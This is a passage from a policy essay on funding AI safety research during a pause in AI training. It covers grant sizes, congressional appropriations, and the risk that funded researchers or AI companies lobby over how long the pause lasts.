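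Publishing every grant and its results would expose some of the waste, and a small budget at the start would limit the damage. Grants could total $200 million in the first quarter, for example, and increase only if outside reviewers found enough good projects. Starting small conflicts with the argument for spending early, and that conflict is hard to avoid during a pause. But people who started preparing a year beforehand could make many of the early mistakes with less money.

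Congress could also pay for safety research through ordinary appropriations instead of a special fund, as it would under IFP's proposal for CAISI. The research would then compete with other needs, and Congress can appropriate money quickly in an emergency when it wants to. For around $100 million a year, this is probably simpler than creating a new institution. For billions, it is riskier, because the research would depend on a majority in Congress agreeing about the danger for as long as the pause lasted.

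Finally, a fund could create a lobby for prolonging the pause. Thousands of researchers might owe their jobs to it, and some would sincerely believe the world needed another year of the pause. The danger would be greatest if these researchers advised the government on whether training could safely resume. Every month of delay could hold back new medicines and economic growth, which IFP counts among the main benefits of more advanced AI.

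Separating the two roles would help. The people who judge whether a pause should end could draw their salaries from a permanent office, and researchers' grants could run for a fixed term whether the pause continued or not. A scientist with 18 months of guaranteed pay would keep it even if training resumed next week. AI companies would also be a powerful lobby for ending a pause early. Even with a fund of $10 billion a year, they would have strong commercial reasons to press for this. 80,000 Hours points out that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to release better models and win its customers, investors and researchers.
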